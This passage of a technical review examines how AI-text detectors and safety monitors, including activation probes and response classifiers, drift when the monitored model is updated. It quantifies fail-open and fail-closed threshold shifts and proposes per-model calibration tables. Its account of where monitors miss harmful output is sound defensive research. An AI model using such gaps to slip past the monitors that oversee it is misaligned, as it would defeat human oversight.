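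Some of the habits that detectors rely on are even more superficial. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) trained detectors for AI-written passages in mathematical papers, leaving out one of 15 models at a time. On proofs by the omitted model, the detection rate at a 0.1% false positive rate fell by 11.0 percentage points for a detector that read the LaTeX source (the typesetting code) and by 6.8 points for one that read an image of the typeset page. Huang et al. suspect that the LaTeX detector relied partly on models' coding habits, such as which symbols they put around a formula, that aren't visible on the typeset page.

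Vocabulary distance could give operators an early warning because measuring it requires no labels or harmful examples. An operator can send the same harmless prompts to the old and new models and compare the words in their answers. The prompts have to match because a change of topic also changes the vocabulary. Small samples inflate the JSD because some rare words appear in only one sample by chance, so the operator needs to compare the result with the JSD between two samples of the same size from the old model. The study includes only two collapses, so it can't provide a reliable cut-off for when to retest a detector.

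### Many detectors or one

A journal doesn't know which model an author may have used, so its screen has to cover all of them. Nakajima and Mizuno compared two ways to do this. The first was to run all 23 specialised detectors and flag an abstract if any of them flagged it. The second was to train one pooled detector on rewrites from all 23 versions. They also tried giving the 23 detectors a joint threshold.

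| Screen | Human abstracts flagged | Median share of rewrites caught | Muse-Glimmer rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, each with its own 1% threshold | 11.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| 23 detectors with a joint threshold | 1.1% | 99.3% | 83.6% |
| One pooled detector | 0.8% | 97.2% | 66.2% |

With separate thresholds, the 23 detectors together falsely flag about one human abstract in eight. If their errors were independent, the rate would be 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%. The actual rate is lower because the detectors often flag the same abstracts, but every extra detector still adds some false alarms.

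To set the joint threshold, the researchers converted each detector's score into a percentile among that detector's scores for human abstracts, then set one threshold on the highest of the 23 percentiles. The combined screen flagged almost as few human abstracts as the pooled detector and caught 17 percentage points more of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Much of the apparent trade-off between using many detectors and using one therefore came from calibrating the 23 separately, although running them all still takes more computation.

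The pooled detector missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites even though its training data included some of them. The fixed training budget may be one reason, since it left only about 138 rewrites per version, but pooled detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on all available rewrites still missed 37.9% on average, ranging from 10.7% to 74.7% depending on the random split. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer alone missed 2.6%, so the model's text is not inherently hard to tell from human writing.

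Training on all the rewrites also caused some detectors to fail in a way that checking the FPR would not reveal. Of 230 such detectors, built from growing sets of versions, 22 caught fewer than half of the rewrites of the median version in their own training data. Those 22 flagged 1.16% of human abstracts on average, compared with 1.14% for the others.

Adding other vendors' models to the training data helps a detector catch text from some new models but not others. Detectors trained on all 22 earlier versions caught 42.5% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, compared with 3.8% for detectors trained only on Meta's earlier models. For GPT-5, the wider training data made almost no difference, with 26.7% caught instead of 26.6%. A likely reason is that no earlier model from any vendor wrote enough like GPT-5.

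### A commercial detector

Pangram, the detector that NeurIPS used, has been through several new model generations. Its developers' *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) reports a TPR above 97% at a 1% FPR for every model tested, and predicts that performance will hold as models become more capable.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram recognised only 34% of the abstracts rewritten by GPT-5.4 as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on older models. In Pangram's own test at the time, the detection rate for GPT-5.4 was 99.5%. The researchers could not explain the gap but suggest it may come from differences in text length, prompts and data. Detection on their abstracts improved considerably after Pangram released version 3.3.2 in May.

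Nakajima and Mizuno later tested version 3.3.2 on 400 rewrites from each of their 23 models. It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. It labelled 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites fully human but missed only 6.5% of GPT-5's, the best result for any model. Training data may account for some of the difference, because GPT-5 had been available for nine months when version 3.3.2 came out and Muse-Glimmer appeared three months afterwards. Age alone doesn't explain the difference, since the correlation between release date and misses across all 23 models was weak and not statistically significant.

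The miss rate also varied by subject, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences, so a detection rate for a new model depends partly on the mix of topics in the test.

Sometimes a new threshold recovers many of the misses. Huang and colleagues tested Pangram 4 on text extracted from PDFs of mathematical papers in which five frontier models had written some passages. Pangram's own labels caught 32.4% of the AI-written proofs and 69.4% of the AI-written prose. When the researchers set their own threshold on Pangram's scores for a 0.1% false positive rate, it caught 65.6% of the proofs and 87.1% of the prose.

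Unfamiliar subject matter is the more likely cause, since Pangram's developers had excluded mathematical prompts from their evaluation. The new threshold is also imprecise, because the researchers set it using 3,000 human passages, and 0.1% of those is only three. Still, many of the missed texts scored above nearly all human writing, so a lower threshold could catch them. Lowering the threshold requires access to Pangram's scores, so an operator who receives only labels cannot do it.

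Detectors can catch up with new models. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Pangram 4.1 flagged no fully human documents and caught 96.7% of fully AI-written ones. The test used a different collection of texts, so it doesn't show how version 4.1 would do on Muse-Glimmer's abstracts.

### What carries over to safety monitoring

In these experiments, the FPR stays near its target because a new AI model does not change what scientists wrote before 2019. Only the TPR falls. Shire and Kim's definitions of failing open and failing closed depend only on harmless flags, so a detector that goes from catching 99% of AI text to catching 4% meets neither definition.

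Human writing does change, but slowly and for other reasons. Ren and colleagues trained a detector on abstracts from 2010 and tested it on sentences from later abstracts. It wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from 2010 and 27% of those from 2020, before AI writing was common.

When a new model replaces the old one, a safety monitor's harmless transcripts change along with the harmful ones, because the new model writes both. The monitor's false-alarm and detection rates can therefore both change, and in different directions. False alarms will rise if the new model's ordinary phrasing resembles what the monitor learned to treat as suspicious, and the monitor will miss more harmful answers if they no longer contain familiar phrases.

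The size of these collapses probably doesn't carry over to safety monitors. An AI-text detector relies mostly on style, which changes between model generations. A safety monitor is supposed to judge content, and instructions for making a weapon are harmful in any style. But a classifier can learn style by accident, for instance if one model wrote most of its harmful training examples and another wrote the harmless ones. It might then fail much as AI-text detectors do.

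Operators of safety monitors also have an advantage over journals, because they usually know which model wrote each transcript. They can use a monitor trained and calibrated for that model, which corresponds to the scenario with a median TPR of 99.9%, instead of one monitor for every model. The finding about joint thresholds still applies to operators who run several monitors on the same transcript and act if any of them flags it.

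Researchers could measure the effect on safety monitors directly by having many models answer the same harmless and harmful prompts, labeling the answers by hand, and reporting a safety classifier's FPR and TPR for each model at one fixed threshold. Published work on response-safety classifiers, which judge whether a model's answer is harmful, covers only parts of this.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five classifiers on answers that eight models wrote to the same 6,795 harmful queries. It measured how often a classifier changed its verdict on an answer when harmless Wikipedia passages were added to the query. On average, 8.4% of verdicts changed, but the rate depended on which model wrote the answer, and no model's answers received the most stable verdicts from every classifier. Of the eight models, Google's Gemma 7B had the fewest changed verdicts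 with two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and the most with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A changed verdict may be a correction or a new mistake, so these figures don't show how often the classifiers miss harmful answers or flag harmless ones.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety classifiers with human labels on 6,642 answers from four open-weight models. It treats a change in the model that wrote the answer as one of three causes of error, along with adversarial prompts and differences in subject. On average, the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. But the sample contained only answers that another classifier had flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy harmless cases. Accuracy on ordinary traffic would probably be much higher, and this sample can't be used to estimate the false positive rate there.

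Safety classifiers' scores may also mean different things for different models. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that six of nine classifiers were overconfident. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites that paper as showing that the problem gets worse on responses from different models. If so, a score of 0.9 could mean a much lower chance of harm in one model's responses than in another's.

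*ExpGuard* (2026) tests how a classifier is affected by the model that writes its training examples. Its developers replaced the 7-billion-parameter model that had written the compliant answers in their training data with a more capable 24-billion-parameter model, keeping the same balance of safe and unsafe labels. F1 on their own test of financial, medical and legal content rose from 92.7% to 94.5%, but results on public benchmarks fell slightly, and they kept the smaller model. Training on a stronger model's answers therefore does not guarantee better results on every kind of response.

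## How far does a frozen threshold drift when the model beneath a probe is updated?

A probe that reads users' prompts allows a cleaner comparison than a classifier that reads models' answers, because the old and new models can process identical prompts. Shire and Kim made this comparison for 16 public updates of open-weight models. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, the old threshold's actual rate changed by a factor of two or more in 11 of 18 cases, while the probe's AUROC hardly changed in any of them.

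### The same prompts through two models

Shire and Kim's probe is a logistic regression on a model's activations at one layer. It averages the activations over the prompt's tokens, standardizes each of the several thousand resulting numbers using its mean and standard deviation on the training prompts, and adds them up with learned weights. They trained each probe on 3,200 prompts, about half of them harmful, and used 800 more to choose the layer at which the probe ranked prompts best. They used only the old model to make that choice.

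The threshold was set for a 1% false positive rate on the old model. The model was then swapped while everything else stayed the same, including the probe's weights, rescaling, layer and threshold.

With 1,000 calibration prompts, a threshold set for a 1% FPR depends on roughly the ten highest scores, so a different sample of prompts can give a noticeably different threshold. To average out this variation, the researchers redrew the split between calibration and test prompts 1,000 times. In each draw, they divided the FPR on the new model by the FPR on the old one, using the same test prompts for both. An average ratio of 2 or more counts as failing closed, and 0.5 or less as failing open. As a control, they ran one unchanged model on two types of GPU, and the ratio stayed between 0.9995 and 1.0029 at every layer.

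The first of the experiment's two phases covered seven updates. Six replaced a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with its developer's instruction-tuned chat version. The seventh replaced the base version of Llama 3 8B with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Shire and Kim tested all seven updates on Aegis 2.0, a collection of prompts labelled safe or unsafe, and repeated two of the updates on a second collection, WildGuardMix, for a total of nine test cells.

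Phase two used only WildGuardMix and covered nine updates. Eight of them started from a model that already had some instruction tuning. Four of the nine were new releases, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2, and the other five were successive training steps within one model's development. The researchers fixed the rule for selecting these updates before they had any phase-two test scores, but phase one had no such rule.

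### Eight of nine, then three of nine

In phase one, the threshold failed closed in eight of the nine cells. In phase two, it failed closed in two and failed open in one. The table lists these eleven cells. The TPR columns are for the 1% threshold.

| Update | Prompts | FPR ratio, 1% target | FPR ratio, 5% target | TPR before | TPR after | AUROC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | Aegis | 17.4 | 5.2 | 39.6% | 79.1% | −0.006 |
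| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 3.5 | 71.3% | 89.4% | −0.004 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | Aegis | 6.8 | 3.0 | 41.3% | 68.1% | +0.001 |
| Llama 3 8B, base to instruct | Aegis | 2.4 | 1.8 | 42.0% | 54.1% | +0.005 |
| Llama 3 8B, base to instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 1.6 | 69.6% | 79.8% | +0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base to instruct | Aegis | 2.2 | 1.8 | 41.1% | 53.5% | +0.004 |
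| OLMo 2 7B, base to instruct | Aegis | 3.1 | 2.1 | 38.0% | 57.0% | +0.004 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | Aegis | 3.2 | 1.8 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.000 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.055 | 0.11 | 73.8% | 36.5% | −0.004 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.3 | 1.6 | 77.3% | 83.9% | −0.001 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first instruction tuning | WildGuardMix | 5.9 | 3.7 | 71.0% | 89.8% | +0.003 |

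In the other seven cells the ratio was between 0.78 and 1.58. The highest was for Qwen2.5-7B, the only phase-one update that stayed within the cut-offs.

The FPR rose most when the Mistral base model was updated to its instruct version, from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's ratio is 17.4, not the 15 these rates imply, because it averages the ratios of the individual draws.) In a batch of 100,000 prompts with 100 harmful ones, false alarms would rise from about 1,000 to about 15,100, and the probe would catch 79 harmful prompts instead of 40. The TPR rose in all ten cells that failed closed, so the drift there leads to more work for reviewers or more refused users, rather than more missed harmful prompts.

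The update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 had the opposite effect, and detection fell by half. In the same batch of 100,000, false alarms would drop from about 1,000 to 55, and correct flags from 74 to 37. About 40% of flags would then be correct, up from 7%.

The fail-open update also changed how the model encodes each token's position and removed a limit on how far back it can attend. These changes probably aren't the whole explanation, because the update from the base version of Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2 made both and had a ratio of 1.01. Shire and Kim tested that update outside the main set. With only one fail-open case among the 18, we can't estimate how often updates have this effect.

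Some of the fail-closed verdicts are borderline. The middle 95% of the redraws includes ratios below 2 for both Llama 3 8B base-to-instruct cells, for Llama 3.1 8B and for the Llama instruct release. Shire and Kim also chose the cut-offs after seeing the first phase-one scores. But the rises for Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and the Llama base-model update are well above the cut-off, and they don't depend on the probe being linear. With a small neural network as the probe, seven of the nine phase-one cells still failed closed, and all nine ratios were within a factor of 1.5 of the linear probe's.

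### A looser target and harder prompts

At a 5% target, five cells failed closed, one failed open and twelve stayed inside the cut-offs. The five cells that changed category had ratios of 2.1 to 3.2 at 1% and 1.6 to 1.8 at 5%, so they moved from just above the upper cut-off to just below it. A smaller ratio at 5% can still mean more false alarms than a larger ratio at 1%. The Mistral base model's update multiplied the 5% rate by about five, so the probe flagged roughly a quarter of harmless prompts.

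Another test gives almost the opposite impression of the looser target. Even without an update, a threshold misses its target somewhat on new prompts because the calibration sample is finite, so Shire and Kim tested whether the updated model missed by clearly more than the old one. It did for two of the seven Aegis updates at the 1% target and for six at 5%. Chance misses are less than half as large at 5%, because the threshold then rests on about fifty prompts instead of ten. Shire and Kim report that this does not account for the difference, and they don't know what does.

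The average FPR on ordinary harmless prompts can also hide a change on difficult ones. The XSTest test set contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the FPR on WildGuardMix rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many of the safe XSTest prompts. After the Mistral base-to-instruct update, a probe at one of the middle layers flagged 48% of them, up from 5%. An operator whose users often ask about security, medicine or violent fiction could see a jump in false alarms after an update that looks harmless on general traffic.

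### A shift and a stretch

Most of this drift follows from two properties of the harmless scores, their mean and their standard deviation. Call these μ₀ and σ₀ on the old model, and μ₁ and σ₁ on the new one. A prompt with an old score of x lies (x − μ₀)/σ₀ standard deviations above the old mean. Suppose the update only shifts and stretches the whole distribution. The prompt's new score is then the same number of standard deviations above the new mean:

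x̃ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀.

Shire and Kim call this the two-moment model. They apply the formula to every old harmless score and count how many of the results are at or above the threshold T. Solving x̃ ≥ T for x gives the same count in another form, as the share of old scores at or above

T′ = μ₀ + (T − μ₁) · σ₀/σ₁.

The update has the same effect on false alarms as keeping the old model and moving the threshold from T to T′. The formula transforms the actual scores and keeps any long tail, so the scores don't need to follow a bell curve.

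For the first section's example monitor, either a shift of 0.5 or a stretch of 1.3 alone raised the FPR from 1% to between 3% and 4%. If an update does both, T′ is (2.326 − 0.5)/1.3, or about 1.40, and the FPR rises to 8%.

Before scoring phase two, Shire and Kim registered a prediction that the model would come within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in at least 80% of cells. They tested it on 63 cells, covering nine updates at seven layers each. The model came within that range in 57 cells (90.5%), compared with 73% for a version that allowed the shift but not the stretch.

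That success rate somewhat overstates the two-moment model's accuracy. In 41 of the 63 cells, the FPR changed by less than a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of "no change" would have been right in all 41. In the other 22 cells, which are a harder test, the two-moment model came within a factor of 1.5 in 17 (77%), and the shift alone did so in nine (41%). Changes in spread therefore matter, and a correction that only re-centred the scores would leave many thresholds off target. The two-moment model also can't predict drift before an update. It needs the updated model's scores on the same prompts whose false-positive rate it reproduces, and an operator who has those scores can count the flags directly.

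In the model's account of the failure, most of the damage comes from a change in the position and scale of the scores, and the information about harm is still present. Probes that Shire and Kim retrained on the updated models ranked prompts about as well as the original probes had on the old ones.

### Why AUROC calls these probes healthy

Shifting every score by the same amount, which leaves AUROC unchanged, roughly reproduces the two most extreme cases. This assumes that both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread. For the Mistral base model, an AUROC of 0.917 then puts the two means 1.96 standard deviations apart. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations takes the FPR from 1% to 15% and the TPR from 36% to 82%, compared with a measured TPR rise from 40% to 79%. For the Mistral instruct release, lowering every score by 0.94 standard deviations cuts the FPR to 0.055%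 and takes the TPR from 70% to 34%, compared with a measured fall from 74% to 37%.

The best-known benchmark of probes under model updates, from Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), uses AUROC. Duan counts a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop and a final value below 0.70 as an operational failure. None of Shire and Kim's 18 probes had gone stale by these criteria. Their largest AUROC change was 0.0058, about a ninth of the smallest fall that counts as a big drop.

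Duan's own results are less reassuring about ranking. He trained probes for four tasks on two small instruct models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them after twelve kinds of update. Quantisation, which compresses the model, produced big drops in 1.9% of 840 cells and no operational failures. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, produced big drops in 43% of cells. QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantised model, produced them in 54%. Merging the LoRA matrices into the weights gave nearly the same results as keeping them separate, so the cause is the change in the weights rather than how an operator serves the model.

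The frequency of big drops also varied by task. They occurred in 57% of cells for personal information probes, 36% for harmful request probes, and 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording. Two of the fine-tunes dealt directly with personal information, which may explain part of the 57%.

Duan also measured the TPR on the updated model with the threshold reset to give a 1% FPR. The median loss was 10 percentage points for harmful requests and nearly 12 for high-stakes conversations, although the median AUROC of the high-stakes probes had fallen by only 0.014. The test sets held about 150 harmless examples at most, so a 1% FPR allows a single false alarm and individual results are noisy. But the losses suggest that a probe can get worse in the far tail of its scores, where operators set thresholds, while its AUROC barely falls.

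He did not measure the false positive rate at a frozen threshold, so his finding that quantisation is mostly harmless applies only to ranking. It doesn't show that an operator can quantise a model and keep the old threshold.

The two studies also differ on how much ranking degrades. In nine LoRA runs on one Mistral model, Shire and Kim found a median AUROC change of about −0.009, while Duan's median for LoRA was −0.037. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports larger losses. According to Shire and Kim, ordinary probes in that work lost 5 to 10 points on average across layers after small fine-tunes that taught refusal.

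Shire and Kim call the gap unexplained, since the models, data and tasks all differ. The choice of layer may contribute. They report results at the layer where each probe worked best, whereas Duan pools six fixed layers. Shire and Kim also found AUROC losses of up to 0.106 at other layers in phase one. An operator who chooses the layer carefully can probably expect stable rankings more often than Duan's averages suggest, though not a stable threshold.

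### Safety training moves the threshold most

Released updates differ in many ways at once, so Shire and Kim also made their own. They fine-tuned the Mistral-7B v0.1 base model with LoRA on three datasets: Alpaca, which contains general instructions, and HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF, which are used to teach safe behaviour. Each run lasted 25, 100 or 400 steps.

The error is the average absolute logarithm of the FPR divided by its target, over all tested layers. The FPR typically missed its target by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 for Alpaca and 4.6 to 13.6 for the two safety collections. On the logarithmic scale, the safety fine-tunes' errors were 5.4 to 7 times as large.

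In all three cases, the error was larger after 25 training steps than after longer training, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Operators therefore can't assume that a brief fine-tune is safe.

The evidence comes from one base model and one training run per collection. Some HH-harmless conversations contained prompts from the test set, but the HH-harmless result persisted when Shire and Kim removed those prompts. PKU-SafeRLHF, which had no such overlap, shows the same pattern.

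Geometry helps explain the difference. A linear probe's score changes only when activations move along the direction of its weights, and nearly all movement in a 4,096-dimensional space is perpendicular to that direction. At the layer the researchers examined, Alpaca moved the average harmless prompt by 16 to 29 standard deviations overall, but by less than 0.05 along the probe's direction. The safety fine-tunes moved it by 22 to 59 overall and by about 0.8 to 3.5 along that direction, towards the harmful side. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training pushes harmless prompts towards what the probe detects as harm, but they present this as an interpretation and do not claim to have shown it.

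The overall amount of change inside a model is therefore a poor guide to what will happen at the threshold. Between the base versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, a standard measure of similarity between activations was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer, yet the FPR more than tripled.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found the reverse combination, with large internal changes but steady rankings. He trained probes on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's instruct version and a distilled version. DeepSeek had made the distilled versions by fine-tuning the base models on reasoning from its R1 model. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027. Tsatsos concludes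 that such probes are reusable.

His flag rates point to the same problem that Shire and Kim found. He tested each probe at its default threshold, an estimated 50% chance that a prompt is unsafe, on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of them on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. These figures are a poor guide to ordinary traffic, since he didn't set the threshold for any target rate and deliberately chose difficult prompts. But they do show that false alarms became more common on successors whose rankings had passed the test for reuse.

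### Leaving the base model

Several results suggest that the largest change comes when a base model first receives instruction tuning. In phase two, the false positive rate rose almost sixfold between the OLMo 2 base model and its first instruction-tuned stage. The next two training steps changed the rate by 5% and 6%. For another model, Tulu 3, two later development steps lowered the rate by 22% and 9%.

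Shire and Kim describe *The base case*, an anonymous submission that became public in October 2026 and reaches a similar conclusion with other models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. *The base case* set a threshold for a 5% FPR and kept it across training stages. Rankings held but the threshold drifted, and it drifted less when the update started from a model that had already been post-trained.

Research on a different kind of probe fits this pattern. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested, across the training stages of OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The probe directions at the three later stages were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger.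 This supports the pattern only indirectly, because two models' scores can be distributed differently along the same direction.

This doesn't show that updating from one chat model to another is safe. The only fail-open case was such an update, and the Llama instruct release more than doubled the FPR. The small changes came from consecutive training steps on the same model, which few operators outside a developer would deploy one after another.

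Prompt format could also explain the contrast between the two phases. In phase one, Shire and Kim gave every model the bare text of each prompt. In phase two, they wrapped prompts for the instruct models in the chat template, the markers that those models expect around a user's message. The phases therefore differ in format as well as in the kind of update. They also differ in their mix of prompts, since Aegis appears only in phase one. The OLMo 2 comparison has the same problem with format, because its first step went from bare text to a template.

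The 15% false-positive rate was thus measured on an instruct model given prompts without its usual chat template. A deployed chat model would receive the template, and its rate could be higher or lower.

Changing which tokens a probe reads can reverse the direction of the failure. Shire and Kim reran phase two with probes that read only the last token of the formatted prompt, instead of the average over the user's message. None of the nine updates then failed closed, and three failed open. The ratio for the Llama instruct release fell from 2.3 to 0.495. The update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 had barely changed the FPR in the original run, but it cut the FPR by three quarters in the rerun. Only the Mistral instruct release failed in the same direction both times. The rerun also used new layers for the probes, so the reading position may not account for all of the change.

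Probes that read a model's answers may drift more than those that read prompts. In a small check of 12 cells, Duan found an average AUROC loss of 0.08 for probes on answers and 0.03 for probes on prompts. Shire and Kim tested only prompts, and only models of up to 9 billion parameters. Tsatsos tested larger models and found that rankings can survive an update at 32 billion parameters, but neither he nor Duan measured how far a threshold set for a 1% FPR would drift at that size.

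## What should a table of per-model thresholds contain?

An operator who runs a monitor on several models needs a threshold for each model and a way to tell when that threshold stops being valid. A table can hold both, with one row for each combination of monitored model, monitor and traffic. Each row records the threshold and the measurements that justify it.

### What identifies a row

Each row should name the dated snapshot of the model, because a provider can change the model behind a product name without announcing it. It should also name the endpoint, the service through which the operator reaches the model, because two services can run the same weights at different numerical precision or add different default instructions.

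A model's default instructions can affect how often a probe raises false alarms. The chat template of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds a default system block that its predecessor's template lacks, and Qwen2.5 changed the default text that Qwen2 used. Shire and Kim's probes flagged 5.2 times as many of XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding prompts after the Llama update, and 2.4 times as many after the Qwen update. Their experiment can't separate the effect of the new instructions from that of the new weights, so a change in either should get a new row. The table can probably leave out the type of GPU, which barely affected the false-positive rate in their control run.

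The row should also include the reasoning setting, the monitor's version and full prompt, and what the monitor sees. *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?* (2025) calibrated a separate threshold for each monitored model and each view of its transcripts, to an FPR of at most 1% on held-out harmless runs. The monitors read about 2,700 tokens per run in the chain-of-thought view and 29,100 in the full view.

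The last part of the key is the kind of traffic. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* applied its text-similarity guardrail, at one fixed threshold, to legitimate replies from two OpenAI models. The guardrail flagged 36% of GPT-6 Luna's replies and 51% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. It flagged none of either model's ordinary acknowledgements of a message. The difference came from tasks that asked the model to quote a text or reuse it as a template. Sol copied the text in full in 93 of 96 such replies, and the guardrail flagged all 96. Luna did so in 30 of 96, and the guardrail flagged 68 of the 96. Sol got more false alarms because it followed its users' instructions more faithfully. An operator whose users often ask for quotations therefore needs a separate row for each model, though one row could cover both if users never ask for them.

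### Three example rows

The table below shows three rows turned on their side, so that each column is one row. All the names and numbers are invented.

| Field | Invented row 1 | Invented row 2 | Invented row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Model A, 14 September 2026 | Model A, 14 September 2026 | Model B, release 2.1 |
| Endpoint | Provider's own service | Provider's own service | Operator's servers, 8-bit weights |
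| Reasoning setting | High | Low | None |
| Monitor sees | Reasoning only | Reasoning only | Activations on the user's prompt |
| Monitor | Language model M, version 3, prompt 12 | Language model M, version 3, prompt 12 | Probe P, version 5 |
| Traffic | Employees' coding tasks | Employees' coding tasks | Customer chat |
| Target FPR | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Calibration transcripts | 6,400 | 6,400 | 64,000 |
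| Threshold | Flag above 0.83 | Flag above 0.74 | Flag above 4.10 |
| Measured FPR (95% interval) | 0.81% (0.61–1.06%) | 0.77% (0.57–1.01%) | 0.086% (0.065–0.112%) |
| TPR (95% interval) | 59% (52–66%) of 200 runs in Sabotage Set 2 | 41% (34–48%) of 200 runs in Sabotage Set 2 | 31% (25–38%) of 200 prompts in Harm Set 4 that Model B answers |
| Date | 2 October 2026 | 2 October 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
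| Expires when | The snapshot or the monitor's prompt changes | The snapshot or the monitor's prompt changes | The weights, precision or chat template change |

Rows 1 and 2 differ only in the reasoning setting. Their false-positive rates are about the same, but the monitor catches far fewer harmful runs at the low setting. Changing the threshold to catch the missed runs would also raise the false-positive rate.

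The measured FPR has to come from a second set of harmless transcripts, because on the calibration set it matches the target by construction. It also needs a confidence interval, because the estimate can be imprecise even with a large sample. Berlin tested his method on credit card fraud, with a target FPR of 0.01%. Of 139,315 legitimate transactions held out from calibration, 13 reached the threshold. That is a rate of 0.0093%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.0050% to 0.0160%, or from half the target to 1.6 times the target.

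### How many harmless transcripts does a row need?

Suppose the true FPR at some threshold is p, and the operator scores n independent harmless transcripts. The share that the monitor flags varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). In about 95% of samples it is within two standard deviations of p. To keep the error below a fraction r of p, the operator needs

2√(p(1 − p)/n) ≤ r · p.

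Squaring both sides and solving for n gives n ≥ 4(1 − p)/(r²p). Since 1 − p is close to 1 when p is small, this is the planning rule that Berlin uses:

n ≈ 4/(r²p).

To measure an FPR of 1% to within a quarter of its value, between 0.75% and 1.25%, an operator needs 4/(0.0625 × 0.01) = 6,400 harmless transcripts. Measuring an FPR of 0.1% with the same relative error takes 64,000. In both cases the operator expects 4/r² = 64 false alarms, where r is the relative error. The precision depends on that count, and a stricter target needs more transcripts only because false alarms are rarer. An operator who can accept a relative error of 50% needs 16 false alarms, or 1,600 transcripts at an FPR of 1%.

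With 1,000 transcripts and a 1% target, the usual threshold is the tenth-highest score. Its true FPR has a 95% range of about 0.5% to 1.7%. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) reports a similar spread for a detector of watermarks in AI outputs. Across 20 random splits into parts of 200 and 800, a target of 5% produced measured rates from 2.4% to 8.6%. The rates averaged 4.8%, close to the target, but single splits were often wrong, and an operator normally has only one.

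The formula assumes independent transcripts. An operator learns much less from a hundred runs of the same task than from one run each of a hundred different tasks. The 192 legitimate replies in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* came from 24 request templates. If the replies had been independent, Luna's 36% would have had a 95% interval of about 30% to 43%. The paper's interval, calculated by resampling whole templates, was 22% to 52%. (Some of the extra width arises because the resampling also let the mix of tasks vary.) The table should therefore list the number of distinct tasks beside the number of transcripts.

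### A guarantee in place of an estimate

If the threshold is set at the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores to target an FPR of 1%, the true FPR will exceed 1% almost half the time. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets and chose a threshold on each for a 5% target. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

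Their solution is to choose a higher-ranked score. Suppose the operator flags everything above the m-th highest of n calibration scores. The true FPR exceeds the target α only if fewer than m of those scores fall within the top α of all harmless traffic. The number that fall there follows a binomial distribution, so

P(FPR > α) = Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to m − 1.

With 1,000 transcripts and a 1% target, the chance of exceeding the target is 46% if the threshold is set at the tenth-highest score, 6.6% at the sixth-highest and 2.9% at the fifth-highest. The fifth-highest score is therefore the lowest threshold that keeps this chance below 5%.

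With too few transcripts, even the highest score isn't safe. The chance that it leaves the FPR above α is (1 − α)ⁿ, the probability that no calibration score falls in the top α. For this to be at most δ, the operator needs

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α),

which gives 299 transcripts for a 1% target and a 5% chance of exceeding it. For a 0.1% target it gives 2,995.

The guarantee lowers the detection rate. A threshold at the fifth-highest of 1,000 scores has an average FPR of 0.5%, half the budget. At that rate, the example monitor from the first section catches 47% of harmful transcripts instead of 57%. The loss is smaller with more data. With 10,000 transcripts, the rule selects the 84th-highest score, which gives an average FPR of 0.84% and a TPR of about 54%.

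The rule protects users and reviewers from excess false alarms, but the monitor misses more harm as a result. Whether to use it depends on which error the operator fears more. It suits a monitor that blocks answers automatically. If a flag only sends a transcript to a reviewer and a miss could be serious, the tenth-highest score is the better choice, provided the reviewers can handle an FPR of 1.7%.

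The guarantee also requires calibration transcripts from the same model and traffic that the monitor will score. Shire and Kim point out that scores from before an update may not meet this condition.

### Coarse scores and ties
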